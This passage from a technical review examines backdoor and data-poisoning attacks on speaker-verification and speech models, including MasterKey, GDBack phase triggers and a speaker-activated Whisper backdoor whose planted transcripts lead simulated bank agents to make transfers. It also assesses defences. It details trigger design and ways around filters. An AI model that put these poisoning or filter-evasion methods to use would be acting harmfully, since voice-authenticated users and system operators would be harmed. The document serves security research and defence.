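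MasterKey describes 53 poisoned models, made by varying the loss function, the amount of poison, the share of speakers affected and the spoken sentence. The 16,430 "enrolled speakers" in its abstract are the same 310 people counted once for each model.

The main results use two loss functions. TE2E, a relative of GE2E, compares a recording with one speaker's centroid at a time, and the other loss is ordinary classification. An attack succeeds if the recording's similarity to the victim's voiceprint is above 0.75:

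| Network | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned (TE2E) | Equal error rate, poisoned (classification) | Attack success, clean | Attack success, poisoned (TE2E) | Attack success, poisoned (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-vector | 4.75% | 5.67% | 10.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-M | 9.37% | 8.46% | 11.2% | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.37% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
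| ResNet-34 | 7.83% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| AERT | 11.3% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 5.56% | 9.63% | 12.4% | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% |

The 100% success rate in the abstract applies to the d-vector and to VGG-M with the classification loss. For the other four networks, the rate was between 70.7% and 79.6%.

At lower poisoning rates, the attack's success depended on the network. It failed completely against the d-vector, which has only two layers, when less than 9% of each speaker's audio was poisoned. Against VGG-M, its success rate varied between 43% and 87.5%. Against ResNet-50 and AERT, the rate was about 80% with 15% of the audio poisoned and still around 40% with 1%. That is a large effect, because the recording had opened almost no accounts on these two deeper networks before the poisoning.

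The d-vector also resisted the attack when fewer than 75% of the speakers in the fine-tuning data carried the artificial voice. The other networks were less sensitive to this share.

In another test, Guo and colleagues poisoned data from between 100 and 500 TIMIT speakers and then attacked all 921 LibriSpeech speakers:

| Speakers in the poisoned data | Accounts opened | Average similarity to the victims |
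|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 |

MasterKey concludes that using a small set of speakers makes the attack less effective against strangers. But by the formula above, an average of 100 voices is almost as good as an average of 500. The larger sets more likely worked better because they contained more poisoned recordings and so changed the network more. The jump from 245 accounts to 862 looks large partly because the average similarity moved from just below the threshold to well above it.

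The wording of the recording made little difference. Five sentences each opened at least 98.4% of accounts on the d-vector model, and a network poisoned with one sentence also accepted others in the same artificial voice. Because the network had learned the voice rather than a particular sound, asking callers to repeat a new sentence would not be a reliable defence.

Guo and colleagues also played the recording through a loudspeaker and captured it with a phone up to a metre away. The success rate was mostly above 80% on the four poisoned networks they tested this way. For the telephone test, they called a second phone and ran the networks on the sound it received. They report the success rate for this test inconsistently, as 80% on all six networks in one passage and as over 60% on average in another. Either figure suggests that the attack can work over a telephone line, but they did not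 call a real bank or any other commercial service.

### Accounts it could open before the poisoning

The clean ECAPA-TDNN network accepted the artificial voice for 64.1% of the 310 victims, or about 199 people. After poisoning through fine-tuning with the classification loss, it accepted the voice for about 219, only about 20 more, while its equal error rate more than doubled. Poisoning added more accounts on VGG-M, but the clean version already accepted the voice for over half the victims. Guo and colleagues mention these results as a sign that the recording is dangerous even without poisoning. The results also mean that the poisoned success rates for these two networks overstate the effect of poisoning.

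The evidence from the other four networks is much stronger, because the success rate rose from less than 5% to more than 70% on each, with both loss functions.

The experiment did not include networks fine-tuned on the same data without the artificial voice. Three of the six networks became more accurate after poisoned fine-tuning with TE2E, presumably because they adapted to the kind of read speech used in the test. That gain may hide some of the harm from the poisoning. Clean fine-tuning on a few hundred readers might also have moved the embeddings closer together and opened some accounts by itself.

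The networks were also surprisingly weak. Idiap's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, a page of test results from the Swiss research institute, lists an equal error rate of 1.0% for a public ECAPA-TDNN on noisy celebrity interviews. Guo and colleagues' clean ECAPA-TDNN had a rate of 5.56% on clear read speech, which ought to be easier. An average voice is more likely to fool a network that separates voices poorly, so the result may not hold for a stronger version of the same design.

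### What a threshold of 0.75 means

Each of the six networks needs its own threshold, although a fixed threshold makes them look comparable. The open-source toolkit SpeechBrain uses a default threshold of 0.25 for speaker verification, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Speaker Recognition API* uses 0.7. The example in Microsoft's *wavlm base plus sv* uses 0.86, with a comment that the best value depends on the dataset.

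A threshold of 0.75 would be too strict to use on some networks. Stan found an average similarity of 0.640 between two recordings of the same person with SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN. If a voiceprint is the average of three such recordings, a typical genuine call scores about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.75 would reject many genuine customers, and an attack that passed it would be impressive.

On other networks, 0.75 is far too lax, and the test with 921 victims must have been one of these cases. Let $v_i$ be the victims' voiceprints, scaled to length one, and $t$ the embedding of the artificial voice. Their average similarity to $t$ was 0.92 in the strongest attack, which sets a lower limit on their similarity to one another:

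$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}v_i\cdot v_j=\|\bar v\|^2\ge(\bar v\cdot t)^2=0.92^2\approx0.85$$

The average vector $\bar v$ is at least as long as its component in the direction of $t$, and its squared length equals the average similarity over all pairs of victims. The average similarity between two different victims was therefore at least 0.85. At a threshold of 0.75, the system would probably have accepted many people's ordinary voices as someone else's.

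A provider would have to set a higher threshold for such a network. The artificial voice might still pass, because 0.92 is higher than the typical score between strangers. Guo and colleagues' main table gives equal error rates at a threshold suited to each network, but attack success rates at 0.75 for every network. Without the false acceptance rate at 0.75, readers cannot tell how much more often the artificial voice passed than an ordinary caller would.

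### Whose data the provider uses

MasterKey also assumes that a provider fine-tunes its network on the attacker's dataset, and in the main experiments the recordings of every speaker in that dataset included the artificial voice. A provider that mixed the purchased data with its own clean recordings would lower the share of affected speakers. The results suggest this would protect a d-vector network, though perhaps not a deeper one.

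Guo and colleagues say that customers who enrolled before the poisoning are vulnerable too, but they did not test this, because they enrolled the victims in the already poisoned network. If a provider kept voiceprints from the old network, the artificial voice would have to match those, and fine-tuning might have made it less similar to them. If the provider recomputed the voiceprints from saved audio, older customers would be as vulnerable as new ones.

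### A universal identity written into training

Zhao and colleagues' attack from the same year has a similar aim, but the attacker controls training. A company that buys a finished network from an outside supplier could face this kind of attack. As reported earlier, merely labeling the attacker's recordings with other people's names worked poorly, because the GE2E loss pushes recordings with different labels apart.

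Zhao and colleagues therefore leave the speakers' own recordings in place and add a term to the loss for some batches:

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{N}S_{l,l}$$

Here $S_{l,l}$ is the score between a recording of the attacker and the centroid of speaker $l$. The slope of this term is −1 for every speaker, so each training step raises all $N$ scores without trading one off against another.

In the success rates given earlier, 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, an attack counts as successful if any of ten different recordings of the attacker is accepted. At the poisoned network's equal error rates of 4.5% on TIMIT and 14.4% on VoxCeleb, the chance that at least one of ten independent strangers would be accepted is about 37% on TIMIT and 79% on VoxCeleb. The backdoor was therefore far more successful than ten strangers would be on TIMIT, but only slightly more successful on VoxCeleb.

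Another version trained the network to accept copies of one recording, and unlocked 87.8% of TIMIT accounts and 83.1% of VoxCeleb accounts. Repeating the same recording should add nothing, so these figures are closer to the success rate of a single attempt and are probably the most convincing in the paper. The thresholds were also fitted to the network rather than fixed in advance. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only a d-vector.

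### Master voices without poisoning

The artificial voice that opened accounts on a clean network is a master voice, a type that researchers had already described. A master voice is a recording altered to match as many people as possible without changing the network. Biometrics researchers use the term "wolves" for people whose voices naturally match many others, and "lambs" for people who are unusually easy to impersonate.

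Marras, Korus and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Optimization for Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, produced master voices that matched about 20% of women and 10% of men, even with the most secure settings they tested. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) improved the method in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*. They repeatedly adjusted a recording to raise its average similarity to 1,000 speakers, then tested it on 1,000 others. Their goal was nearly the same as MasterKey's, but they altered the sound and left the network unchanged.

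At a threshold that admitted 1% of ordinary impostors, the new master voices matched 69% of women and 38% of men on average. The original recordings had matched 2.4% and 0.5% or less. These results are easier to interpret than those at a fixed threshold of 0.75 because the threshold was tied to the false acceptance rate. At the looser equal-error-rate threshold, the master voices matched about 97% of both groups. A bank that admitted only one impostor in 10,000 should see much lower rates, but Marras and colleagues did not test a threshold that strict.

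Most of these voices worked only on the network the researchers had made them for. In one test, recordings made for a network called VGGVox matched 89.6% of women on that network but only 2.7% to 5.5% on three others, little better than unaltered recordings. The altered recordings relied on a carefully shaped hiss, not a change in the speaker's voice. Simulated playback through a loudspeaker made them nearly useless unless the researchers had allowed for playback when making them.

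Voice cloning gave weaker results, but they transferred better to other networks. Marras and colleagues adjusted the identity of a synthetic speaker until the voice matched many women in LibriSpeech. It matched 38.5% of them on the original network and between 12.9% and 29.9% on the other three. Match rates were lower on VoxCeleb, and for men on one network the master voices did worse than the recordings they started from. MasterKey's speech also succeeded on two clean networks, which is consistent with these results because it too had a central voice and came from a substitute network.

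Women were consistently easier to impersonate, but the researchers could not explain why. They also found that one recording aimed at both sexes did not work well, as the example with two groups would suggest. If the same difficulty applies to MasterKey, its 100% success against both men and women is further evidence that poisoning had moved the voices very close together.

Borodin and colleagues warn that even a network with a low equal error rate can have a few "universal" embeddings that rank among the closest matches for many recordings. Kato looked for such embeddings among 1,168 Japanese voice actors in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026). With all eight networks tested, some actors were the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many others, though the statistical evidence was fragile.

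### Comparing a caller with everybody else

A voice that resembles everyone has an obvious weakness. Kato points out that deployed systems do not use raw cosine similarity directly for the decision, but also adjust the score by comparing the voice with unrelated speakers. In a simple version, the system scores the caller against this background group and computes

$$s'=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the claimed customer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the caller's similarities to the group. Anna should score far higher against her own voiceprint than against the group. An average voice scores about the same against both, so its adjusted score is near zero however high $s$ is.

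*The SpeakIn System Description for CNSRC2022* (2022) describes a competition entry that makes such an adjustment and also subtracts the average embedding for that kind of speech before comparing two embeddings. The subtraction removes the direction that all the voices share, which an average voice depends on.

Guo and colleagues tested neither step, and their use of raw similarity probably makes MasterKey look stronger than it would be against a system with both. Marras and colleagues also suggested using a background group to expose master voices, but did not test the idea. The group would have to resemble the customers. If it contained only English speakers, a voice aimed at speakers of another language might match few of them and go undetected.

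### Removing whatever is closest to the average

Activation clustering, which had found every tone from the clustering attack, found only 28% of MasterKey's recordings at a poisoning rate of 15% and 8% at a rate of 2%. The artificial voice lies among the ordinary speakers, so it does not form a separate group. Guo and colleagues instead propose filtering the dataset before training. The defender runs it through a clean network, averages all the embeddings and removes any recording whose embedding is too close to the average, which is where the artificial voice lies.

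In a test on 2,500 ordinary recordings from 50 speakers and 50 poisoned recordings, the filter found all the poisoned recordings and removed no ordinary ones. This is promising, but the test was very small. A dataset with thousands of speakers may include real people whose voices are close to the average, and the defender's network may place the average voice in a different position than the attacker's network did.

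An attacker could evade the filter by moving the artificial voice slightly away from the centre. The filter's cutoff was 0.1, which Guo and colleagues call a cosine distance in one place and a Euclidean distance in another. If it is a cosine distance, a recording just outside the cutoff has a similarity of 0.9 to the average. Moving the artificial voice there in a direction unrelated to the speakers would multiply its similarity to each of them by 0.9. A score of 0.92 would fall to 0.83, still above the threshold of 0.75. If the distance is Euclidean, the score would fall by only half a per cent.

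The defender could widen the cutoff, but only until the filter began to remove real speakers. With $\rho=0.5$, typical speakers have a similarity of 0.71 to the average, which leaves a wide margin. With $\rho=0.85$, the similarity is 0.92, so even a cosine cutoff of 0.1 would remove typical speakers. The filter is therefore least useful on the crowded networks where MasterKey works best.

Ordinary label cleaning might be enough on a network that separates voices well. If $\rho$ was below 0.25 and the poisoned clips did not dominate the speaker's average, an average voice would fall below a similarity of 0.5, the stricter of Qin and colleagues' two thresholds.

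A defender could also search for one voice that appears under many names. Moving the artificial voice away from the centre would not hide it from this search. The attacker could try to evade the search by using fewer names or several voices, but using fewer names stopped the attack on the d-vector, and using several voices would require more login attempts.

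## Hidden changes to speech, and whether clean training removes them

Tones, clicks and MasterKey's artificial voice are extra sounds in the training data, so a defender can in principle search for them. An attacker can instead use a fixed change to the speech itself as the trigger. Researchers have tried changing pitch, speed, loudness and phase. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that delays some frequencies slightly more than others without changing the strength of any of them.

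### Magnitude, phase and delay

Any recording is a sum of pure tones of different frequencies. Each tone has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. Engineers write the two together as one complex number for each frequency $\omega$:

$$X(\omega)=|X(\omega)|\,e^{i\phi_x(\omega)}$$

A filter multiplies this number by another, $A(\omega)$. If $A(\omega)$ has length one, the tone keeps its magnitude and only its phase changes. An all-pass filter has this property at every frequency.

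GDBack's filter computes each output sample from the three latest input samples and the two previous output samples. With two fixed coefficients $a$ and $b$, its effect is

$$A(\omega)=\frac{b+a\,e^{-i\omega}+e^{-2i\omega}}{1+a\,e^{-i\omega}+b\,e^{-2i\omega}}$$

The numerator has the same coefficients as the denominator, in reverse order. Factoring $e^{-2i\omega}$ out of the numerator leaves $1+a\,e^{i\omega}+b\,e^{2i\omega}$, which is the complex conjugate of the denominator and therefore has the same magnitude. The factor $e^{-2i\omega}$ has magnitude one, so $|A(\omega)|=1$ at every frequency, whatever the coefficients.

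The filter adds its own phase $\phi_A(\omega)$ to the phase of the speech. The group delay measures how late this makes each frequency arrive:

$$\tau(\omega)=-\frac{d\phi_A(\omega)}{d\omega}$$

Delaying a whole recording by a time $d$ changes the phase by $-\omega d$, so the group delay is $d$ at every frequency. In GDBack the phase falls steeply around one frequency and gently elsewhere, so only the sound near that frequency arrives noticeably late. Passing the recording through several identical filters multiplies the delay without changing the magnitude.

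Two earlier attacks also used phase. PhaseBack writes fixed phase values into chosen parts of the spectrum, and StealthPhase copies a phase pattern from a reference recording. GDBack adds the same shift to each recording's existing phase, so the poisoned recordings share a transformation but contain no fixed pattern.

ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network can learn this trigger even though their spectral features describe magnitude and discard phase. The filter preserves magnitude over the whole recording, but the features describe short frames. The largest delay Xiong and colleagues used is roughly as long as the usual 10-millisecond step between frames, so some energy moves from one frame into the next. The two networks probably learn that small shift. RawNet3 works on the waveform and can use phase directly.

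### Results with 251 known speakers

Xiong and colleagues built one set of 251 speakers from LibriSpeech and another from VoxCeleb1, and divided the recordings into three-second segments. They filtered a random 5% of the training segments and labeled the filtered segments as one target speaker. They trained three kinds of network in the ordinary way and tested the attack on filtered recordings of speakers other than the target.

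| Data and network | Accuracy, clean network | Benign accuracy, poisoned network | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 98.35% | 98.89% | 99.70% |
| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 99.60% | 99.56% | 98.71% |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 99.09% | 99.33% | 94.89% |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 75.09% | 74.24% | 94.66% |
| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 76.73% | 78.27% | 97.82% |
| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 80.42% | 81.36% | 96.24% |

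The mean attack success rate was 97.00%, ranging from 94.66% to 99.70%. Benign accuracy never fell by more than 0.85 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack. The 99.70% in the table, for ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech, is the highest rate among five target speakers. The other four gave rates between 95.57% and 99.02%.

The VoxCeleb1 networks were weak. In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, and a clean network reached 94.49% accuracy even with hundreds more speakers to tell apart.

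A poisoning rate of 5% greatly increases one speaker's share of the data when all the poisoned segments carry that speaker's name. If 251 speakers start with equally many segments, 5% of the total is about 12.5 speakers' worth. The target then has about 14 times as many segments as anyone else, and more than 90% of them contain another person's voice. Counting the segments under each name would expose this. Ye and colleagues needed only 0.6% for their speed-based trigger, but in a collection of 1,000 speakers that is still six speakers' worth under one name.

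All of these results are for closed-set identification, in which the attacker can use the target's label and the network has to pick one of the 251 speakers. Verification of new customers is harder to attack, and Fortier and colleagues' clicks were far less successful there. Xiong and colleagues did not test GDBack on verification, so its 97% result does not measure the chance of getting into a bank account. The result applies more directly to a system trained on the same fixed group it later has to recognise, such as the staff of one building.

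### Phase as the active ingredient

To find what activates the backdoor, Xiong and colleagues tested a poisoned ECAPA-TDNN network on 1,000 recordings of people other than the target. The network classified 99.80% of the recordings as the target when they kept the phase of the filtered speech, but 0.30% when they kept only its magnitude, close to the 0.20% for untouched recordings.

The low figure was almost certain in advance because an all-pass filter barely changes the magnitude, so combining the filtered magnitude with the original phase nearly reproduces the original recording. In a second, more informative test, Xiong and colleagues applied the filter and then reversed its phase shift, and the rate fell to 0.10%. The backdoor therefore responds to the phase shift itself, not to some other trace of processing.

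After training, moving the filter's centre frequency by an eighth in either direction cut the attack success rate from 98.70% to 1.50% or less. Weakening the filter also reduced the rate, while most stronger versions worked at least as well as the original. The attack also worked at other centre frequencies if the attacker used them during training, so a defender cannot assume that such a trigger will be at any particular frequency.

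### Six rival triggers

Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other triggers. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the same six combinations of data and network. The quality scores come from UTMOS and NISQA, two programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trigger | What it changes | Mean attack success | Range | UTMOS | NISQA |
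|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | – | – | – | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| PBSM | Raises the pitch and hides a short sound | 99.95% | 99.84–100.00% | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Speed Master | Playback speed | 97.86% | 92.59–99.93% | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| GDBack | Delay of some frequencies | 97.00% | 94.66–99.70% | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| PhaseBack | Fixed phase values | 90.58% | 65.34–99.12% | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| ASMA | Rise and fall of loudness | 83.59% | 61.27–97.83% | 3.64 | 3.97 |
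| StealthPhase | Phase copied from other speech | 76.09% | 59.42–95.73% | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| PaddingBack | Padding within a recording of unchanged length | 65.31% | 25.56–82.97% | 3.99 | 4.04 |

The pitch-based trigger, PBSM, succeeded almost every time but badly degraded the sound. None of its recordings scored above 3 on UTMOS, while 99.0% of GDBack's did. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) introduced PBSM as stealthy, on the grounds that the raised pitch of the speech masks the inserted sound. It may do so, but a listener would still notice that the whole recording sounds strange.

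Speed Master succeeded slightly more often than GDBack on average, but GDBack combines a high success rate with almost unchanged sound. A speech recognition program made errors in 6.48% of words before the filtering and 6.73% after. However, all the quality scores come from software, and nobody reports asking people to listen. The poisoned segments are also falsely labeled as the target's speech, so a listener who compared one with the target's real voice would hear a different person.

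Xiong and colleagues' comparison may understate how well the competing attacks work. Their version of Speed Master reached 92.59% with RawNet3 on LibriSpeech after poisoning 5% of the data. Ye and colleagues had reported 98.87% with the same kind of network and the same collection after poisoning only 0.6%. A similar difference in training may have lowered the rates for PhaseBack and PaddingBack, so their low rates do not prove that the designs are poor.

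### Filtering that spares the trigger

The simplest defence is to process each recording before the network receives it, in the hope of damaging the trigger. Xiong and colleagues tried four kinds of processing on LibriSpeech. In each cell below, benign accuracy comes first and attack success second:

| Processing | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89% / 99.70% | 99.56% / 98.71% | 99.33% / 94.89% |
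| Halving the sampling rate | 10.32% / 91.81% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 55.60% / 96.72% |
| Low-pass filter | 13.59% / 98.92% | 13.39% / 96.82% | 94.13% / 98.21% |
| Small random phase changes | 98.85% / 99.66% | 99.56% / 98.65% | 99.22% / 94.85% |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.92% / 99.66% | 99.56% / 98.75% | 98.31% / 93.40% |

The last two methods had little effect on the trigger because group delays add up. A second all-pass filter adds its own delay without removing the first. Only the reverse of the attacker's filter would cancel the attacker's delay, and the defender doesn't know which filter the attacker used.

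The first two methods remove the high frequencies, which ruined ordinary recognition in ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network, but most attacks still succeeded. One reason may be that recognition needs more information than the backdoor does. To pick one voice out of 251, a network relies on many fine details across the spectrum, and speech without high frequencies is unlike its training data. The backdoor depends on a single regular cue, which the network learned from recordings of hundreds of different people. The filter's delay also extends weakly into the lower frequencies, so part of the cue survives.

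A network may simply classify muffled speech as the target speaker whether or not the trigger is present, particularly if so much of the training data is labelled as one speaker. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often filtered clean speech was classified as the target. For ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network, the rate could have been as high as 86 to 90%, since they misidentified that share of clean recordings.

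RawNet3 provides better evidence. After low-pass filtering, it still identified 94.13% of clean recordings correctly, so it can have mistaken no more than about 6% of them for the target. Yet 98.21% of the attacks succeeded, so enough of the trigger had survived the filter to work.

Speed Master was just as hard to remove. After low-pass filtering, benign accuracy was 66.82% and attack success was 99.14%. Ye and colleagues also tried a high-pass filter, smoothing and noise reduction, and attack success stayed above 99% with each. Speed Master's resistance to filtering is easier to understand than GDBack's, because changing the speed affects the pitch and timing of the whole recording, not just one frequency band.

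GDBack also withstood noise and echo. Background noise 5 decibels below the speech cut ECAPA-TDNN's benign accuracy from 98.9% to 45.8%, but attack success fell only from 99.7% to 98.2%. With music at the same level, benign accuracy was 28.7% and attack success was 97.0%. The strongest echo tested weakened the attack more, with benign accuracy at 40.2% and attack success at 82.0%.

Xiong and colleagues also played 200 filtered recordings per network through a smartphone and recorded them with a computer a metre away. The attack success rate was 96.5% for ECAPA-TDNN, 99.0% for the x-vector network and 78.0% for RawNet3. RawNet3's rate had been 96.0% without playback, and it may have fallen more than the others because the network relies on the waveform, which loudspeakers and rooms distort. In all three cases the attacker had to play processed audio, since nobody can delay part of their own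 voice while speaking. A working liveness check would therefore hinder GDBack, although filtering did not.

### Attempts to detect and repair GDBack

Xiong and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor in the trained network using Neural Cleanse. For each speaker, this method searches for a small change that would make the network attribute every recording to that speaker. If an unusually small change is enough, the speaker is considered suspicious. The real target's anomaly score was 1.71, below the method's threshold of 2, and several speakers who were not targets scored about as high or higher.

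They then tried to repair the poisoned ECAPA-TDNN by fine-tuning it for 50 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. On LibriSpeech, attack success fell only slightly. On VoxCeleb1 it hardly changed, even though benign accuracy gradually improved.

The earlier formula for a training step suggests why. The step is proportional to $g$, the slope of the loss on the new recording. If a network already recognises the speakers in its clean training data, its loss on that data is near zero, so $g$ is small and little changes. The slope was probably larger on VoxCeleb1, but clean recordings do not contain the trigger, so the network can improve on ordinary speech and still assign filtered speech to the target.

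Pruning, which removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean recordings, was no better. It is used on the theory that a backdoor occupies parts of the network that ordinary speech does not use. When Xiong and colleagues removed many neurons, attack success fell, but so did benign accuracy, apparently because the backdoor and ordinary recognition shared much of the network.

Pruning gave a similar result against Speed Master. Ye and colleagues removed neurons at random from the last layer of RawNet3, and attack success was mostly unaffected until they had removed about 40%. Beyond that point, benign accuracy also dropped substantially. Random removal is a weak form of pruning because it doesn't target the neurons involved in the backdoor.

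### A person's voice as the trigger

Other experiments show that clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor completely. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) attacked models that transcribe speech or respond to it directly. The backdoor activates whenever one chosen person speaks in their natural voice, so the attacker does not need to play or alter anything at the time of use.

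The attacker trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to tell 251 LibriSpeech readers apart while it continues to transcribe them, which makes the speaker's identity easier to use inside the model. In the second, the attacker trains it on 20 minutes of the target's speech labelled with a fixed sentence instead of the correct transcript, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Only two of the 20 minutes have to be real, and a voice cloning program produces the rest.

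When the actor Judi Dench was the target, OpenAI's transcription model Whisper-medium produced the planted sentence for 90.2% of her unseen recordings and 1.7% of other people's. With four other actors as targets, the average success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. Limiting the sound to the telephone band reduced Dench's figure to 53.2%, though this result varied very widely between training runs.

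This attacker controls the fine-tuning, which is more than GDBack requires. But the first stage may not be essential. Training only on the relabelled data worked about as well for the fixed sentence (84.9% against 83.5%), although it caused more transcription errors. Someone who could only supply data might achieve much the same effect.

A speaker check would not stop this attack, because the voice is genuine. In one test, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to insert a request for a $5,000 transfer into transcripts of the target's speech. They gave these transcripts to four AI agents with access to a simulated bank, and the agents carried out 47.9% to 82.3% of the transfers, depending on the agent.

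The researchers then fine-tuned the compromised models on clean speech. They used VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection, and VoxCeleb recordings with and without the target speaker. The table gives the share of the target's recordings that still produced the planted sentence:

| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
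| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

After clean training, the backdoor's success rate was at most 2.3% in Whisper-medium. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a multimodal model that takes in audio directly, kept more of the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues report that training it on VoxPopuli, one of three clean datasets, lowered the average success rate for two target speakers from 46.5% to only 32.5%. The rate fell by about half for Patel and by a tenth for Watts. The other two datasets worked better, and correctly transcribed speech from the target removed the backdoor every time.

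It is therefore too early to say that multimodal models in general resist clean fine-tuning. The evidence for Whisper-medium is more consistent, but it also comes from only two voices.

Differences in the clean data may explain why Whisper-medium lost its backdoor and GDBack's network did not. Xiong and colleagues reused recordings the network had already been trained on, while Krčo and colleagues used new ones. The triggers also differ in how much they share with clean data. Any human voice has something in common with the target's, so training on each correct transcript also makes the model slightly more likely to transcribe the target correctly. Ordinary recordings have much less in common with GDBack's pattern of delays. Neither team tested these explanations.

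### Pruning and fine-tuning against other triggers

A backdoor in a large speech model can spread to many products built on it. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) altered HuBERT and WavLM, two public speech models that developers adapt to their own tasks. When a sound such as a siren or a barking dog is present, the altered model produces nearly the same internal description whatever anyone says. The attacker does not need to know which task a developer will choose. Performance fell sharply when the siren sounded on all nine tasks tested, including speaker identification and verification. The backdoor disrupts recognition and is not designed to make the system accept a chosen impostor.

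The backdoor survived the usual fine-tuning. Developers often train only a small network on top of such a model, which leaves the manipulated part unchanged. In speech recognition on recordings with the siren, removing 60% of the model's neurons reduced the word error rate from 98.4% to 37.3%, still far above the 11.4% for ordinary recordings. Very long fine-tuning of the whole model helped more, but it took about 12.8 times as much training time and had to be repeated for each task.

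*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports in a comparison table that the pitch-based trigger's attack success falls from at least 95% to about 45% after fine-tuning and about 65% after pruning. The paper takes these figures from earlier work, and elsewhere it attributes the 65% to fine-tuning. The figures suggest that neither method is enough, but they are too uncertain to rank the two.

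The results of these experiments depended more on which weights the defence changed and what the clean data contained than on what the defence was called. "Fine-tuning" meant brief training on familiar recordings for GDBack, training on new speech for Whisper-medium, and training a small added network for HuBERT.

### What a defender has to know in advance

The most effective repairs used information that a defender would not normally have. Reversing GDBack's filter reduced attack success to 0.10%, but this requires the filter's exact settings. Correctly labelled speech from the target removed every speaker-activated backdoor tested, but the defender has to include the right person. That might be possible with a few hundred known users, but the target could be anyone if the model is for the general public.

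Mohammadi and colleagues' detector for the pitch-based trigger also needs to be told which band of high frequencies contains the inserted sound. It measures the energy in that band and combines it with other signs, such as unusual pitch. Together with a second network, it reduced attack success to 4.17% on LibriSpeech and 11.11% on VoxCeleb. But an attacker could move the sound to a different band.

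In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2024) try to remove the trigger while keeping the words. Their program learns which parts of a spectrogram belong to the trigger and blanks them out. On models that recognise spoken commands, it reduced attack success from at least 97.95% to less than 10% for added noises and high-pitched pulses. Training it requires about 100 poisoned recordings and their clean counterparts. The method also assumes that the trigger and the speech occupy different frequencies or moments. When the trigger was random noise, which overlaps with speech, processing recordings that had no trigger lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

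Such a program would probably leave GDBack's trigger intact. The trigger lies in the recording's phase, and the program changes only the magnitude before rebuilding the recording with its original phase. There is also no separate sound to blank out.

Fine-tuning and pruning require less knowledge of the trigger, but an operator can't check whether they worked. The researchers who measured the attack success rates above had planted the backdoor themselves and could play the trigger. An operator can measure only benign accuracy, which was already normal before the defense, so they can't tell whether 2% or 98% of attacks would still work. The operator also needs clean data from a source the attacker could not reach.

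*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these requirements by testing each incoming recording instead of changing the network. Its detector needs some trusted recordings and the speaker name the network returns for each recording, but no knowledge of the trigger. It first makes 15 copies of the recording and mixes in other people's speech. An ordinary recording soon gets a different name, while a robust trigger keeps forcing the same one. The detector then makes 11 copies with milder changes, such as slight noise, echo or a different speed. Ordinary speech should keep its name through these changes, but a fragile trigger may stop working, and the name then changes.

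The two tests complement each other because triggers fail in different ways. A fixed tone survives mixing, while a trigger based on the echo of a particular room is easily disturbed by another echo. STRIP, an older detector that relies only on mixing, had an equal error rate of 0.77% for a fixed tone but 30.19% for the room echo. Ye and colleagues found that STRIP also could not distinguish their speed-altered recordings from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' detector had equal error rates of 0.51% for the tone, 7.53% for the echo and 8.47% for the pitch-based trigger, and averaged 4.54% over seven triggers.

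They also tested the detector on verification with Zhai and colleagues' clustering attack and got an equal error rate of 1.2%. That is encouraging for banks, though the trigger was again a tone, the easiest kind to detect. The seven triggers did not include GDBack. Xiong and colleagues' test with a background speaker suggests that mixing would expose many GDBack recordings, since 88.2% of attacks still succeeded when interference reduced benign accuracy to 49.2%.

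At the average equal error rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one ordinary call in 22. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more triggers. The detector also has to run the network 26 extra times for each call.

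## Replaced recordings in a user's account: the Guardian experiments

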